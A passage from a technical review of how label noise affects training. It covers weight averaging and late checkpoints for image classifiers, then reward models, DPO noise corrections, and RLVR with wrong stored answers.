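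With 40% noise, a single network's test error was lowest at about epoch 5, then rose until about epoch 50. The weight-averaged network's error fell over the same period. The ensemble's error showed no such rise, and an ensemble of weight-averaged networks did best at about epoch 60. The table gives test errors when Ranjan and colleagues chose the epoch by the validation error of single networks, and when they chose it by the error after averaging.

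| Label set | Single network | Weight average, epoch chosen before averaging | Weight average, epoch chosen after averaging | Ensemble of averages, epoch chosen before | Ensemble of averages, epoch chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% | 8.30% | 8.24% |
| CIFAR-10-N, about 17% noise | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% | 24.80% | 23.50% |
| CIFAR-10-N, about 40% noise | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% | 44.30% | 42.88% |
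| CIFAR-100-N, about 40% noise | 58.68% | 54.94% | 53.18% | 51.34% | 50.26% |

Choosing the epoch after averaging lowered the error by a further one to two points on the noisy sets but made almost no difference on the original labels.

The errors look high because the validation and test labels contain human mistakes too. Converting them to true errors with the formula for uniform noise gives implausible results. For single networks, the true error comes out at about 14% with 17% noise and about 12% with 40% noise, which would mean that the additional wrong labels helped. This is probably because the networks learned some of the annotators' systematic mistakes and repeated them on test images, where they matched the noisy labels and were counted as correct. The reported improvements therefore measure agreement with noisy labels, and the improvement in true accuracy could be larger or smaller.

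Ranjan and colleagues also used these data to test early-learning regularization on human errors. At 40% noise, single networks had an error of 46.94% with the regularizer and 46.84% with cross-entropy. The regularizer also did slightly worse at 17% noise. The researchers suggest that the differences were so small because the validation and test labels were noisy. Noisy labels would shrink an improvement, but with uniform noise at a 40% rate, a five-point gain would still appear as about 2.8 points. Another possible reason is that they had already chosen the best epoch for each network. Early stopping prevents much of the memorization that the regularizer is designed to prevent, leaving it less to improve.

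### Why averaging weakens memorized labels

Ranjan and colleagues plotted separate training curves for the clean and mislabeled examples in the 40% noise set. Error fell earlier on the clean examples, as it does in many experiments with artificial noise. In the epochs when single networks got worse and averaged ones improved, weight averaging lowered the error on clean training examples and raised it on mislabeled ones, measured against the wrong labels they were given. The averaged network had memorized fewer of the wrong labels and learned more from the correct ones.

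They also found that the predicted class changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often for mislabeled training examples as for clean ones. They infer that wrong labels have an unstable effect on the network, which averaging can cancel, while the effect of clean examples is consistent enough to remain.

The instability is consistent with the earlier calculation for the learning rate, in which random disturbances erase what a network has learned from a single example. But that calculation does not explain why averaging reduces memorization. It assumes that a parameter fluctuates around a fixed value that fits the wrong label, so averaging would bring the parameter closer to that value and strengthen memorization. The measurements instead suggest that the network fits the same wrong label in different ways at different epochs, and that the average of these solutions fits it less well.

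How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its networks make the same mistakes. Suppose that spillover leads each of seven networks to misclassify a certain kind of image 30% of the time. A majority vote is wrong only about 13% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 30% of the time if all seven misclassify the same images. Averaging should therefore do little against systematic labeling errors, which every network is likely to learn.

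Ranjan and colleagues illustrated their explanation by training 16 small networks to separate two spirals, with 20% of the labels flipped. The individual networks' boundaries had sharp spikes around the mislabeled points, while the ensemble's boundary was much smoother. However, each network trained on a random half of the examples, so any given wrong label was missing from the training data of about half the networks. This would have weakened the label's effect on the ensemble even if all the networks trained on it had memorized it in the same way.

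### Other data and the limits of reversal

The pattern also appeared on FMoW, a collection of satellite images in 62 categories of land and building use. Its labels are mostly correct, but some images do not show enough detail to identify the category. Single networks had an average test error of 43.20% at the epochs chosen for them and 43.18% at epoch 48. The chosen epochs were around 15 but varied widely between runs. Averaging the networks from epoch 48 gave an error of 34.93%, compared with 37.95% for averaging the earlier ones.

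A constant learning rate gave the worst single networks on FMoW but the best averaged ones. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that networks vary more when the rate stays high, so averaging has more variation to cancel.

Test loss on FMoW was even more misleading than test error. Single networks had their lowest loss, 1.58, at about epoch 2, and their loss rose to 2.83 by epoch 50. But after averaging and temperature scaling, the networks from epoch 50 had a loss of 1.31, compared with 1.49 for the earlier ones. Part of the rise in loss came from overconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct. In some other experiments, though, the loss curve had a hump only after temperature scaling.

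Averaging later networks did not always help. On Reddit-12k, a set of online discussion threads, choosing the epoch after averaging raised the ensemble's error from 50.34% to 51.26%, and the averaged curve had a hump that was absent from the curves for single networks. On Yelp reviews, the error barely changed. Ranjan and colleagues expect little benefit when the data have little noise, when regularization already prevents overfitting, or when the dataset is so large that training repeats each example only a few times.

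### Instruction tuning

Ranjan and colleagues also tested averaging on a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, which they trained to follow instructions better. They used 8,850 examples from Guanaco, which contains only the highest-rated conversations from the larger OpenAssistant Conversations dataset. They updated all of the model's parameters, kept the learning rate constant, and repeated the six-epoch run eight times.

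They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, and the share of next tokens the model predicted wrongly. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Perplexity | Next-token error | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.756 | 32.84% | 46.64% |
| Weight average, epoch chosen before averaging | 3.471 | 30.81% | 46.78% |
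| Weight average, epoch chosen after averaging | 3.461 | 29.68% | 47.03% |
| Ensemble of averages, epoch chosen before | 3.245 | 30.16% | 47.23% |
| Ensemble of averages, epoch chosen after | 3.142 | 28.93% | 47.54% |

For perplexity and next-token error, single models got worse between epochs 1 and 2 while the averaged models improved. The same happened on MMLU between epochs 2 and 3. According to the paper's abstract, choosing the epoch after averaging made the MMLU improvement over a single model more than 1.5 times as large. It grew from 0.59 to 0.90 percentage points, which is a small difference, especially since individual runs varied a lot, and the ensemble requires running eight models instead of one.

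The experiment also does not show that the model learned correct answers before wrong ones, because it had no known mislabeled examples and no separate curves for correct and wrong answers. Ranjan and colleagues call the data noisy because the next token in a training conversation is only one of several good choices. The result does show that a rise in a single model's test loss after one epoch is not enough reason to discard the later checkpoints.

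Saving a checkpoint every 0.7 epochs worked best, although other intervals were only slightly worse. With a checkpoint every 0.1 epochs, the best stopping point came about two epochs later, probably because an average of more checkpoints can tolerate more overfitting in each one.

### Combining models trained on different tasks

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) examined a related question without repeating the label-noise experiments. They trained separate versions of Qwen 3.5 on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual data and safety, then merged them into one model. They used three model sizes, up to four billion parameters, and trained each version for five times as many steps as it took to reach its lowest validation loss.

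The best stopping point depended on the merging method. A simple average of the parameter changes worked best when each version stopped training before reaching its lowest validation loss. By the end of the longest training runs, the merged model's average accuracy had dropped by 14 to 23 percentage points. TIES, a method that removes small changes and resolves conflicts between increases and decreases before averaging, worked best when the versions trained well past their lowest validation loss. It then scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than when it merged the versions saved at that loss.

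This supports the point that the best individual model need not be the best one to combine, but it also limits the advice to keep training before averaging. Ranjan and colleagues averaged networks that had learned the same task, so useful changes were likely to agree. In Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, each version learned a different task, and longer training can make their changes conflict. Horoi and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, also found that longer training harmed merged models, even with TIES, but used smaller models and different training settings. Kozodoi and colleagues tested only one model family with a constant learning rate.

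## Reward models and preference tuning over several epochs

Developers often improve a language model by training it on people's preferences between its responses. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The two responses and the choice form a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns from many such pairs to score responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

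Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward, or score. This is the logistic loss of a two-class classifier whose output is the difference between the two rewards. If an annotator chooses the worse response, the gradient for that pair points the opposite way, as it does for a mislabeled image. When such mistakes are random, we expect a reward model to learn from the correct majority first and memorize the mistakes later.

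### Disagreement, close calls and a liking for length

A photo of a truck has a correct label even if annotators get it wrong, but a comparison between two responses may not. The responses can be about equally good, or people may choose differently because one values detail and another values brevity.

The labelers who ranked responses for InstructGPT, a series of OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness.

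An agreement rate does not determine how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeler independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two labelers then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 72.6% when e is about 16%. But if labelers are always right about clear pairs and choose at random on close ones, they agree at the same rate when 55% of the pairs are close. A perfect reward model would match about 84% of the labels in the first case and only 73% in the second.

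Im and Li model both situations. In their mislabeled data, each label flips with probability ε. In their uncertain data, the annotator chooses A over B with probability

σ((r*(A) − r*(B))/ω)

where r* is the true reward and a larger ω makes the choice more random. With ω = 1, annotators choose the better response 88% of the time when the true gap is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. Most of the wrong choices therefore fall on pairs where the two responses differ little.

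Other mistakes follow a pattern, and length is the best-known example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured it in three datasets. WebGPT contains answers to questions, labeled by human annotators. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues with pairs of responses from a language model that was told to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other, so no person chose between them.

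In all three datasets, the preferred response was more often the longer one. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset before and after balancing it by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often. They also measured the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Reward model accuracy, before and after balancing | Correlation with length, before and after balancing |
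|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was little more accurate than chance, which suggests that the original had learned mostly about length, though the smaller dataset may have caused some of the drop in accuracy. On RLCD, the rewards stayed almost as closely tied to length after balancing, so having equal numbers of longer and shorter preferred responses does not always remove the length bias.

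Longer answers can contain more information, so a preference for them isn't always an error. But if annotators choose worse responses because they are longer, they will do so across many pairs, and a network tends to learn such systematic errors early. PPO then transfers the bias to the language model. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the resulting language model beat the model it was trained from in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Other language models judged these comparisons, and they may also be biased toward longer answers.

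### One epoch or several

Developers usually train a reward model for a single epoch. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT because validation loss quickly got worse with more epochs. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

A reward model can overfit within one epoch when the same responses appear in many training pairs. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each response appears in K − 1 of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Using all the pairs from a prompt in the same update stopped the overfitting and improved validation accuracy and loss.

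Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If a labeler mistakenly ranks the worst response first, all eight of its pairs wrongly label it as the better one. If the pairs are then shuffled, the reward model gets eight separate updates toward the same mistake in each epoch. The number of epochs is therefore an incomplete measure of how often a reward model trains on the same material.

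Cohere found that the reward model for Command A, a language model it released in 2025, memorized so much during a second epoch over the same data that its performance collapsed. Cohere therefore trained it for one epoch on about four million pairs with less reliable labels, which a group of other reward models had relabeled, and then on about 350,000 higher-quality pairs.

Singhal and colleagues normally stopped training a reward model when its validation accuracy stopped rising, after one or two epochs. To study how training proceeds, they also trained for five epochs, and accuracy had not dropped significantly by the end.

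These results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's warning is about validation loss, while Singhal and colleagues report accuracy. As with image classifiers, loss can rise without any change in accuracy. For example, if further training tripled every reward gap, accuracy would stay the same, but the model would be more confident in its mistakes, which could raise the loss.

Whether inflated gaps matter depends on how developers use the rewards. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so tripling every reward has no effect. PPO usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so tripling the rewards makes the penalty relatively weaker. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that accuracy was a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling.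 For RLHF, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the results also depended on the training setup. Stable accuracy over five epochs therefore does not show that a reward model is still as suitable for PPO.

The training method may explain some of the remaining difference. Singhal and colleagues appear to have trained their reward models with LoRA. Like QLoRA, LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters, which may limit memorization.

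### A single comparison that goes wrong

A second epoch could harm the reward model by making it memorize wrong labels. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) instead attribute the harm to how cross-entropy loss handles comparisons that are rare in the data, a possible cause that doesn't require any annotator to make a mistake.

Their example has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators choose response 1 over either of the others with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. The dataset compares response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, enough to estimate the gap between their rewards well, but compares response 1 with response 3 only once.

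With a probability of 0.27, this one comparison goes to response 3. It then contributes a loss of

−ln σ(r(3) − r(1))

which keeps falling as r(3) rises above r(1) and has no minimum at any finite gap. Complete training therefore makes the gap infinite. A language model that maximizes this reward will always give response 3, whose true reward is 0.

If response 1 wins the comparison, the gap becomes infinite in the other direction. The ranking is then correct, but the reward model assigns probability 1 to an outcome that should occur only 73% of the time. Response 2 would win the other 27% of new comparisons between the two, and each of those would add an enormous loss. So rare comparisons can raise test loss even when their labels are right.

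Zhu and colleagues describe where training ends. The table shows how gradient descent gets there from equal rewards when response 3 wins its only comparison. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the loss is summed over all comparisons.

| Time | r(1) − r(2) | r(1) − r(3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −2.53 |
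| 100 | 1.00 | −4.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −7.31 |

Response 1 gains reward from its many wins over response 2, so the model at first ranks it above response 3, even though response 3 won their single direct comparison. Later in training, the model fits that comparison and reverses the ranking, just as it fits mislabeled images after correctly labeled ones. Stopping at any time before 0.6 would keep the correct ranking.

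The table also shows a weakness of this explanation. Once the ranking has reversed, the gap grows by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in training time, so a second epoch, which doubles the training time, would add about 0.7. That could noticeably raise the loss, but it is hard to see how it would cause a sudden collapse unless the reward model can change its scores for individual responses much faster than in this example.

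Zhu and colleagues also prove a more general result. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the fully trained reward model has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large expected loss. In that problem, the rare comparison makes up 1/n of the population from which the n examples come. It has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the dataset, and when it does, the worse response is preferred 27% of the time. The chance of both is about 10%, slightly above the theorem's 9% bound.

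In many real datasets, annotators compare a given pair of responses only once, so nearly every comparison is rare in this sense. But a real reward model computes scores from features that many responses share, rather than scoring each response independently, so other pairs limit how far apart it can push the scores of any one pair. The example is most relevant to features that appear in only a few responses.

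### Wrong labels, rare comparisons or repetition

Repetition may also be harmful in itself. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating a small part of a language model's training text many times could raise test loss partway through training, even though most of the text appeared only once. They studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, so we can't infer from their result how much repetition would harm a reward model.

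InstructGPT's reward model overfit within a single epoch, which fits this explanation because the model saw responses repeatedly but each comparison only once. It also fits the other two, because repeated responses give the model more chances to memorize a labeler's mistake and to inflate the score of a response that won all its comparisons.

The three explanations imply different remedies. Suppose ten annotators judge the same pair and split seven to three. Training on the majority's choice would remove many mistakes, so it should help if memorized wrong labels are the main problem. But the gap that minimizes the loss for that pair would still be infinite. Training on all ten votes would make it ln(7/3), or about 0.85, which addresses the problem of rare comparisons. If repetition itself is the main problem, neither change would help as much as replacing old pairs with new ones.

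Deliberately flipping some labels would be another test. If memorizing wrong labels causes the decline in validation accuracy, the decline should get steeper as more labels are flipped, and the reward model should start predicting the flipped labels at about the time validation accuracy falls. Neither OpenAI's nor Cohere's result separates the possible causes in this way. Memorization seems the most likely reason for a sudden fall in accuracy, while rare comparisons better explain a rise in loss that leaves accuracy unchanged.

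### Replacing hard labels with soft ones

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, is a form of label correction. In each epoch, it uses the reward model's predictions to adjust the labels, turning them from hard choices into probabilities. The reward gap that best fits a soft label y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which is finite as long as y is neither 0 nor 1.

A simplified calculation shows why this treats common and rare comparisons differently. Suppose that in each epoch, the model's prediction p moves a fraction a · n of the way towards the average label y, where n is the number of times the dataset contains the comparison. At the same time, the label moves a fraction b of the way towards the prediction. The quantity a · n · y + b · p then never changes, so the two must meet at

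(a · n · y + b · p) / (a · n + b)

where y and p are their starting values. Take a = 0.001 and b = 0.01. For a comparison that occurs 1,000 times with an average label of 0.731 and a first prediction of 0.5, the meeting point is 0.729, so the data decide almost everything.

For the single comparison that response 3 won, the label starts at 1. By the time the model has learned from the common comparison, it gives response 3 a probability of about 0.38 of beating response 1. The label and this probability meet at 0.43, so the model's preference for response 1 stays slight.

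Zhu and colleagues report that iterative data smoothing recovered the true rewards in the three-response example and improved reward training with neural networks. In theory, the method learns the true preference probabilities for pairs that occur often and largely ignores the rest. This protects against stray labels but also discards correct information about unusual responses. Like other forms of label correction, it does not protect against a bias that the model learns early.

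Cohere also trained Command A's reward model on soft labels. In the second stage, the most reliable pairs had a label of 0.999, so their loss was lowest when the rewards differed by 6.9. Tied pairs had a label of 0.5, so their loss was lowest when the rewards were equal.

### Correcting DPO for a known share of flips

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the language model with a frozen copy from before the training, called the reference model. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it. The margin m is this value for the chosen response minus the value for the rejected one, multiplied by a constant β. The loss is

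L(m) = −ln σ(m)

so the margin plays the role of the reward gap, and a single pair again has no finite best value.

Consider pairs in which annotators without flips would choose A with probability η. If each label flips with probability ε, the share of labels in favor of A becomes

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η)

and the best margin falls from ln(η/(1 − η)) to ln(q/(1 − q)). With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Random flips at any rate below 50% weaken a preference without reversing it.

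Biased labeling mistakes can reverse the preference that direct preference optimization (DPO) learns. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) models label noise with a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose response A is better than response B in 80% of cases, but A is shorter and the labelers favor longer responses, so A's wins are flipped 50% of the time and B's wins only 5% of the time. Then q, the share of labels that favor A, is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.41, and DPO learns to prefer B.

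For random flips at a known rate, a noise-corrected loss removes the bias:

L_corrected(m) = ((1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

If we average this loss over both possible observed labels, the terms from the flips cancel and leave the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed rDPO in 2024, and Qu and colleagues describe it as a debiased loss of this kind. A simpler method, cDPO, smooths the labels instead, with the loss (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m).

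The average tells us little about a second epoch, though, because a repeated pair always comes with the same observed label. With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the best margins are:

| Loss | Many similar pairs with independent flips | One pair, repeated without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.05 | infinite |
| Noise-corrected | 2.20 | infinite |
| Smoothed labels | 0.59 | 1.39 |

The noise-corrected loss recovers the true value of 2.20 when there are many similar pairs, but on a single repeated pair it keeps increasing the margin. Ordinary DPO's gradient fades as the margin grows, whereas the corrected gradient levels off at ε/(1 − 2ε), which is a third of ordinary DPO's maximum gradient when ε is 0.2. The correction could therefore speed up memorization over several epochs. Smoothed labels stop the margin at a finite value but understate real preferences.

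### What Im and Li prove

Im and Li asked how well DPO and related methods can rank new pairs after training on noisy ones. Their theorem covers an early stage of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. They chose this stage because developers often fine-tune language models for a limited number of steps.

The theorem describes each example by the language model's last internal activations, scaled to the same length so that they lie on a sphere. The examples form two clusters. In one cluster, the preferred response is a particular token, and in the other, it is a different token. The labels flip at random with probability ε. If the clusters are far enough apart and

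ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(ln N / N)

then with high probability the trained model ranks new pairs wrongly at a rate of at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here N is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and C and c are constants that the theorem does not specify.

More data makes training more tolerant of noise. The square root is 0.21 for 100 examples and 0.03 for 10,000, so the permitted noise rate approaches 50% with enough examples. Cluster tightness matters even more. With 4,096 dimensions, as in some Llama models, the exponential is about 0.02 for γ = 0.1 and less than one in a million for γ = 0.2. Training needs many more examples to keep the error low when clusters are looser or the noise rate is higher.

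Im and Li checked the assumptions with Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic datasets about different behaviors, such as willingness to make certain trades. The activations had nearly equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the mean of their cluster. They also trained the model with DPO and two related losses at different noise rates and report that the results followed the theory closely.

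These datasets are much simpler than ordinary preference data, in which both responses are long texts and the better one differs from prompt to prompt. The high similarity shows that the clusters are tight, but they could still be close together. The theorem also doesn't cover the later stage of training, when a model has time to fit individual flipped labels. Like Liu, Razavian and colleagues' proof for the early phase of training a linear classifier, it shows why a short run can succeed despite noise, but it doesn't estimate the damage from a second epoch.

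### Reversing doubtful pairs

A preference pair has only two possible orders, so if the given one is wrong, the opposite must be right, unless the pair is a tie. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses this to correct suspect labels during training instead of discarding them. Image labels are harder to correct because a mislabeled image could belong to any of the other classes.

The method subtracts a running average of the margins from each pair's margin and divides the result by a running estimate of their spread. A softmax then turns this standardized margin z into three weights. A high z gives more weight to keeping the label, a strongly negative z to reversing it, and a z near zero to treating the pair as a tie. The loss for a pair combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the responses swapped, and a term that keeps the margin small. Training starts with ordinary DPO and adds the corrections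 later, mainly for pairs where one weight dominates.

This method relies on the model learning reliable preferences before it fits the flipped labels. When Cho and colleagues removed both the initial period and the confidence requirement, the average win rate against ordinary DPO on four test sets fell from 59.0% to 48.9%. Removing only the option to reverse labels lowered it to 51.6%. Reducing the influence of uncertain pairs without correcting them gave a win rate of 53.4%.

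Cho and colleagues then flipped some of the training labels at random and compared the resulting models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 80 Vicuna test prompts. ROPO, the strongest alternative, filters out suspect pairs and limits their influence.

| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% | 51.3% |
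| 10% | 65.6% | 55.0% | 46.3% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 43.1% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 33.8% |

With 80 prompts, chance can move a win rate by five or six percentage points, which may be why two of the methods did best with 20% of the labels flipped. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test set, PLC-DPO had a mean win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, but the judge was a reward model, which may have biases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO beat DPO in 56.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and ROPO did almost as well at 56.5%.

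The weights are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. With 5% of the labels flipped on purpose, about 27% of the total weight went to reversing labels. Some of the original labels were probably wrong too, but the standardization also adds to the reversal weight, because it gives a negative z to every pair with a below-average margin, even if the model agrees with the label. The weights do partly distinguish flipped pairs from unflipped ones. With 20% of the labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

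Cho and colleagues admit that the margin can be misleading when the language model and the reference model share a systematic error. If both models favor long responses, the method could reverse a correct label because the chosen response is short.

### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Qu and colleagues leave all the labels unchanged but train a small additional network to weight the pairs. They translate prompts into Chinese and back into English, and reward the weighting network when the language model ranks the two responses in the same order before and after translation. This replaces the set of carefully checked labels commonly used to adjust such a network.

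Llama-2-7B was trained for one epoch on two datasets with randomly flipped preference labels, TL;DR for summaries and HH for dialogue. GPT-5.1 compared the outputs with those from ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, allowing ties. The last three columns give the win percentage minus the loss percentage.

| Dataset, labels flipped | Average weight, unflipped and flipped | Flipped share of total weight | Learned weights | Fixed weights | rDPO |
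|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72, 0.33 | 10% | 47.6 | 44.3 | 32.9 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69, 0.39 | 20% | 52.6 | 53.0 | 41.4 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56, 0.41 | 33% | 49.5 | 36.5 | 41.1 |
| HH, 20% | 0.54, 0.39 | 15% | 44.9 | 45.0 | 25.3 |
| HH, 30% | 0.54, 0.40 | 24% | 60.8 | 49.4 | 32.5 |
| HH, 40% | 0.52, 0.50 | 39% | 24.0 | 20.0 | 22.1 |

At a 20% flip rate on TL;DR, the weights cut the flipped pairs' share of the total by half, but on HH at 40% they hardly changed it. Errors in the original data may be part of the reason. If a quarter of the HH labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would raise the share of wrong labels to only 45%, because some flips would correct old mistakes. A quarter of the unflipped labels would then be wrong, and a quarter of the flipped labels would be right.

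The fixed weights are σ(m), the probability the model gives to the observed label. They work like a gradual version of small-loss selection, and in three of the six settings they did about as well as the learned weights. In every setting, smoothed labels (cDPO) lost to ordinary DPO more often than they beat it. The noise-corrected loss did much better, as its best margins would suggest for a run that uses each pair once.

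Cho and colleagues also compare their method with a baseline called rDPO, but they attribute it to Park and colleagues rather than to Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan. Its results, including a win rate of 26.9% on Vicuna with 30% of the labels flipped, may therefore not be evidence about the noise-corrected loss.

Both 2026 papers report results after one epoch. The gains show that wrong labels can do harm even when a model sees each of them only once, and that the model can be used to identify some of them in time to limit the harm. The results don't show whether the corrections would hold up over further epochs, when the margins on uncorrected flips start to reflect memorization.

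### Which pairs a reward model learns first

During the first epoch, the model has not trained on a pair until that pair's own update. If the model's margin already goes against a flipped label before that update, the model must have learned this from other data. The lower weights for flipped pairs in Qu and colleagues' experiments therefore suggest that the model learns general preferences before individual flipped labels, much as image networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. The evidence is indirect because they report average weights, not separate training curves.

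In the five-epoch runs, Singhal and colleagues recorded the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response for each training pair, and averaged it over epochs 2 to 5. Most of the averages were close to zero, so the reward models separated the two responses only weakly in most pairs. The pairs with large positive gaps were mainly those in which annotators had preferred the longer response. In pairs with large negative gaps, where the model scored the rejected response much higher, annotators had usually chosen the shorter response.

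The models had learned a simple shared feature, length, and applied it even to pairs whose labels contradicted it, after several updates on those labels. This resembles the early phase of training in image networks, when they classify mislabeled images by their true class. But length does not determine which response is better, so some of the contradicting labels may be careful judgments by annotators who were not swayed by it. A filter that removed pairs with large negative gaps would discard those judgments.

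When Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, about half the data, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 58.8% on WebGPT and from 70% to 59.5% on Stack. The correlation with length remained at 0.67 on WebGPT, so selecting pairs by how the model learns them did not remove the length bias in that case.

The averages leave out the first epoch and combine the other four, so they do not show when the gaps formed or whether any changed sign. But they suggest that the models had not memorized many of the labels that contradicted length, which would help explain why five epochs reduced accuracy so little.

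It also means that these runs could not have shown a second descent. In image networks, test error usually falls again only after the network has fitted most of the wrong labels, and even in Ranjan and colleagues' pretrained ResNet18, the second descent began only around epoch 50. The longest preference-training run described here lasted five epochs, and Cohere stopped repeating the data after seeing the results of the second epoch.

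## Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on noisy answers

Before developers train a language model on preferences, they usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses written by people. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model overfitted after one epoch, as measured by validation loss, but that further epochs improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings of its responses. OpenAI chose the final version by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

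The measures disagree because a demonstration is only one of many good responses. Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, A and B, and a bad one, C, and labelers write A or B equally often. A model that gives these responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has an average validation loss of 0.92. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss rises to 1.55 because B has become very unlikely, even though the model now gives the bad response 5% of the time instead of 20%.

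OpenAI would have stopped training after one epoch if it had relied on validation loss, but it continued because of preference ratings. Ranjan and colleagues also found useful checkpoints in their instruction-tuning experiment after a single model's loss had begun to rise. Neither study shows whether a model learns good demonstrations before faulty ones, because neither tracked the two separately. A reward model can share its labelers' biases, such as a preference for longer answers, so its score is more reliable when people's ratings agree with it.

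### Rewards for matching a stored answer

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers can train a model without demonstrations. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a problem and a stored final answer. The model writes several attempts, and a program called a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the attempts at the same problem:

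advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the stored answer is wrong and the model makes eight attempts. If none of them matches the stored answer, every advantage is 0 and the problem doesn't change the model. If one matches, it gets an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each, even if some of them are correct.

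In supervised classification, a wrong label has the largest effect when the network assigns it a low probability, whereas a wrong answer in RLVR has an effect only if the model produces it. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, while one with a probability of 30% appears in about 94%.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong stored answer inactive if the model has exactly zero probability of producing it, and active otherwise. Language models give almost any text some small probability, so in practice the boundary depends on how many attempts the model makes.

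### Clean and mislabeled problems improve together at first

Yang and colleagues used GRPO, with eight attempts per problem, to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, on 800 mathematics problems. They made between 10% and 90% of the stored answers wrong. For inactive noise, they stored text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they stored incorrect answers the model produced during training. If these answers changed between epochs, the model had no fixed wrong answer to memorize.

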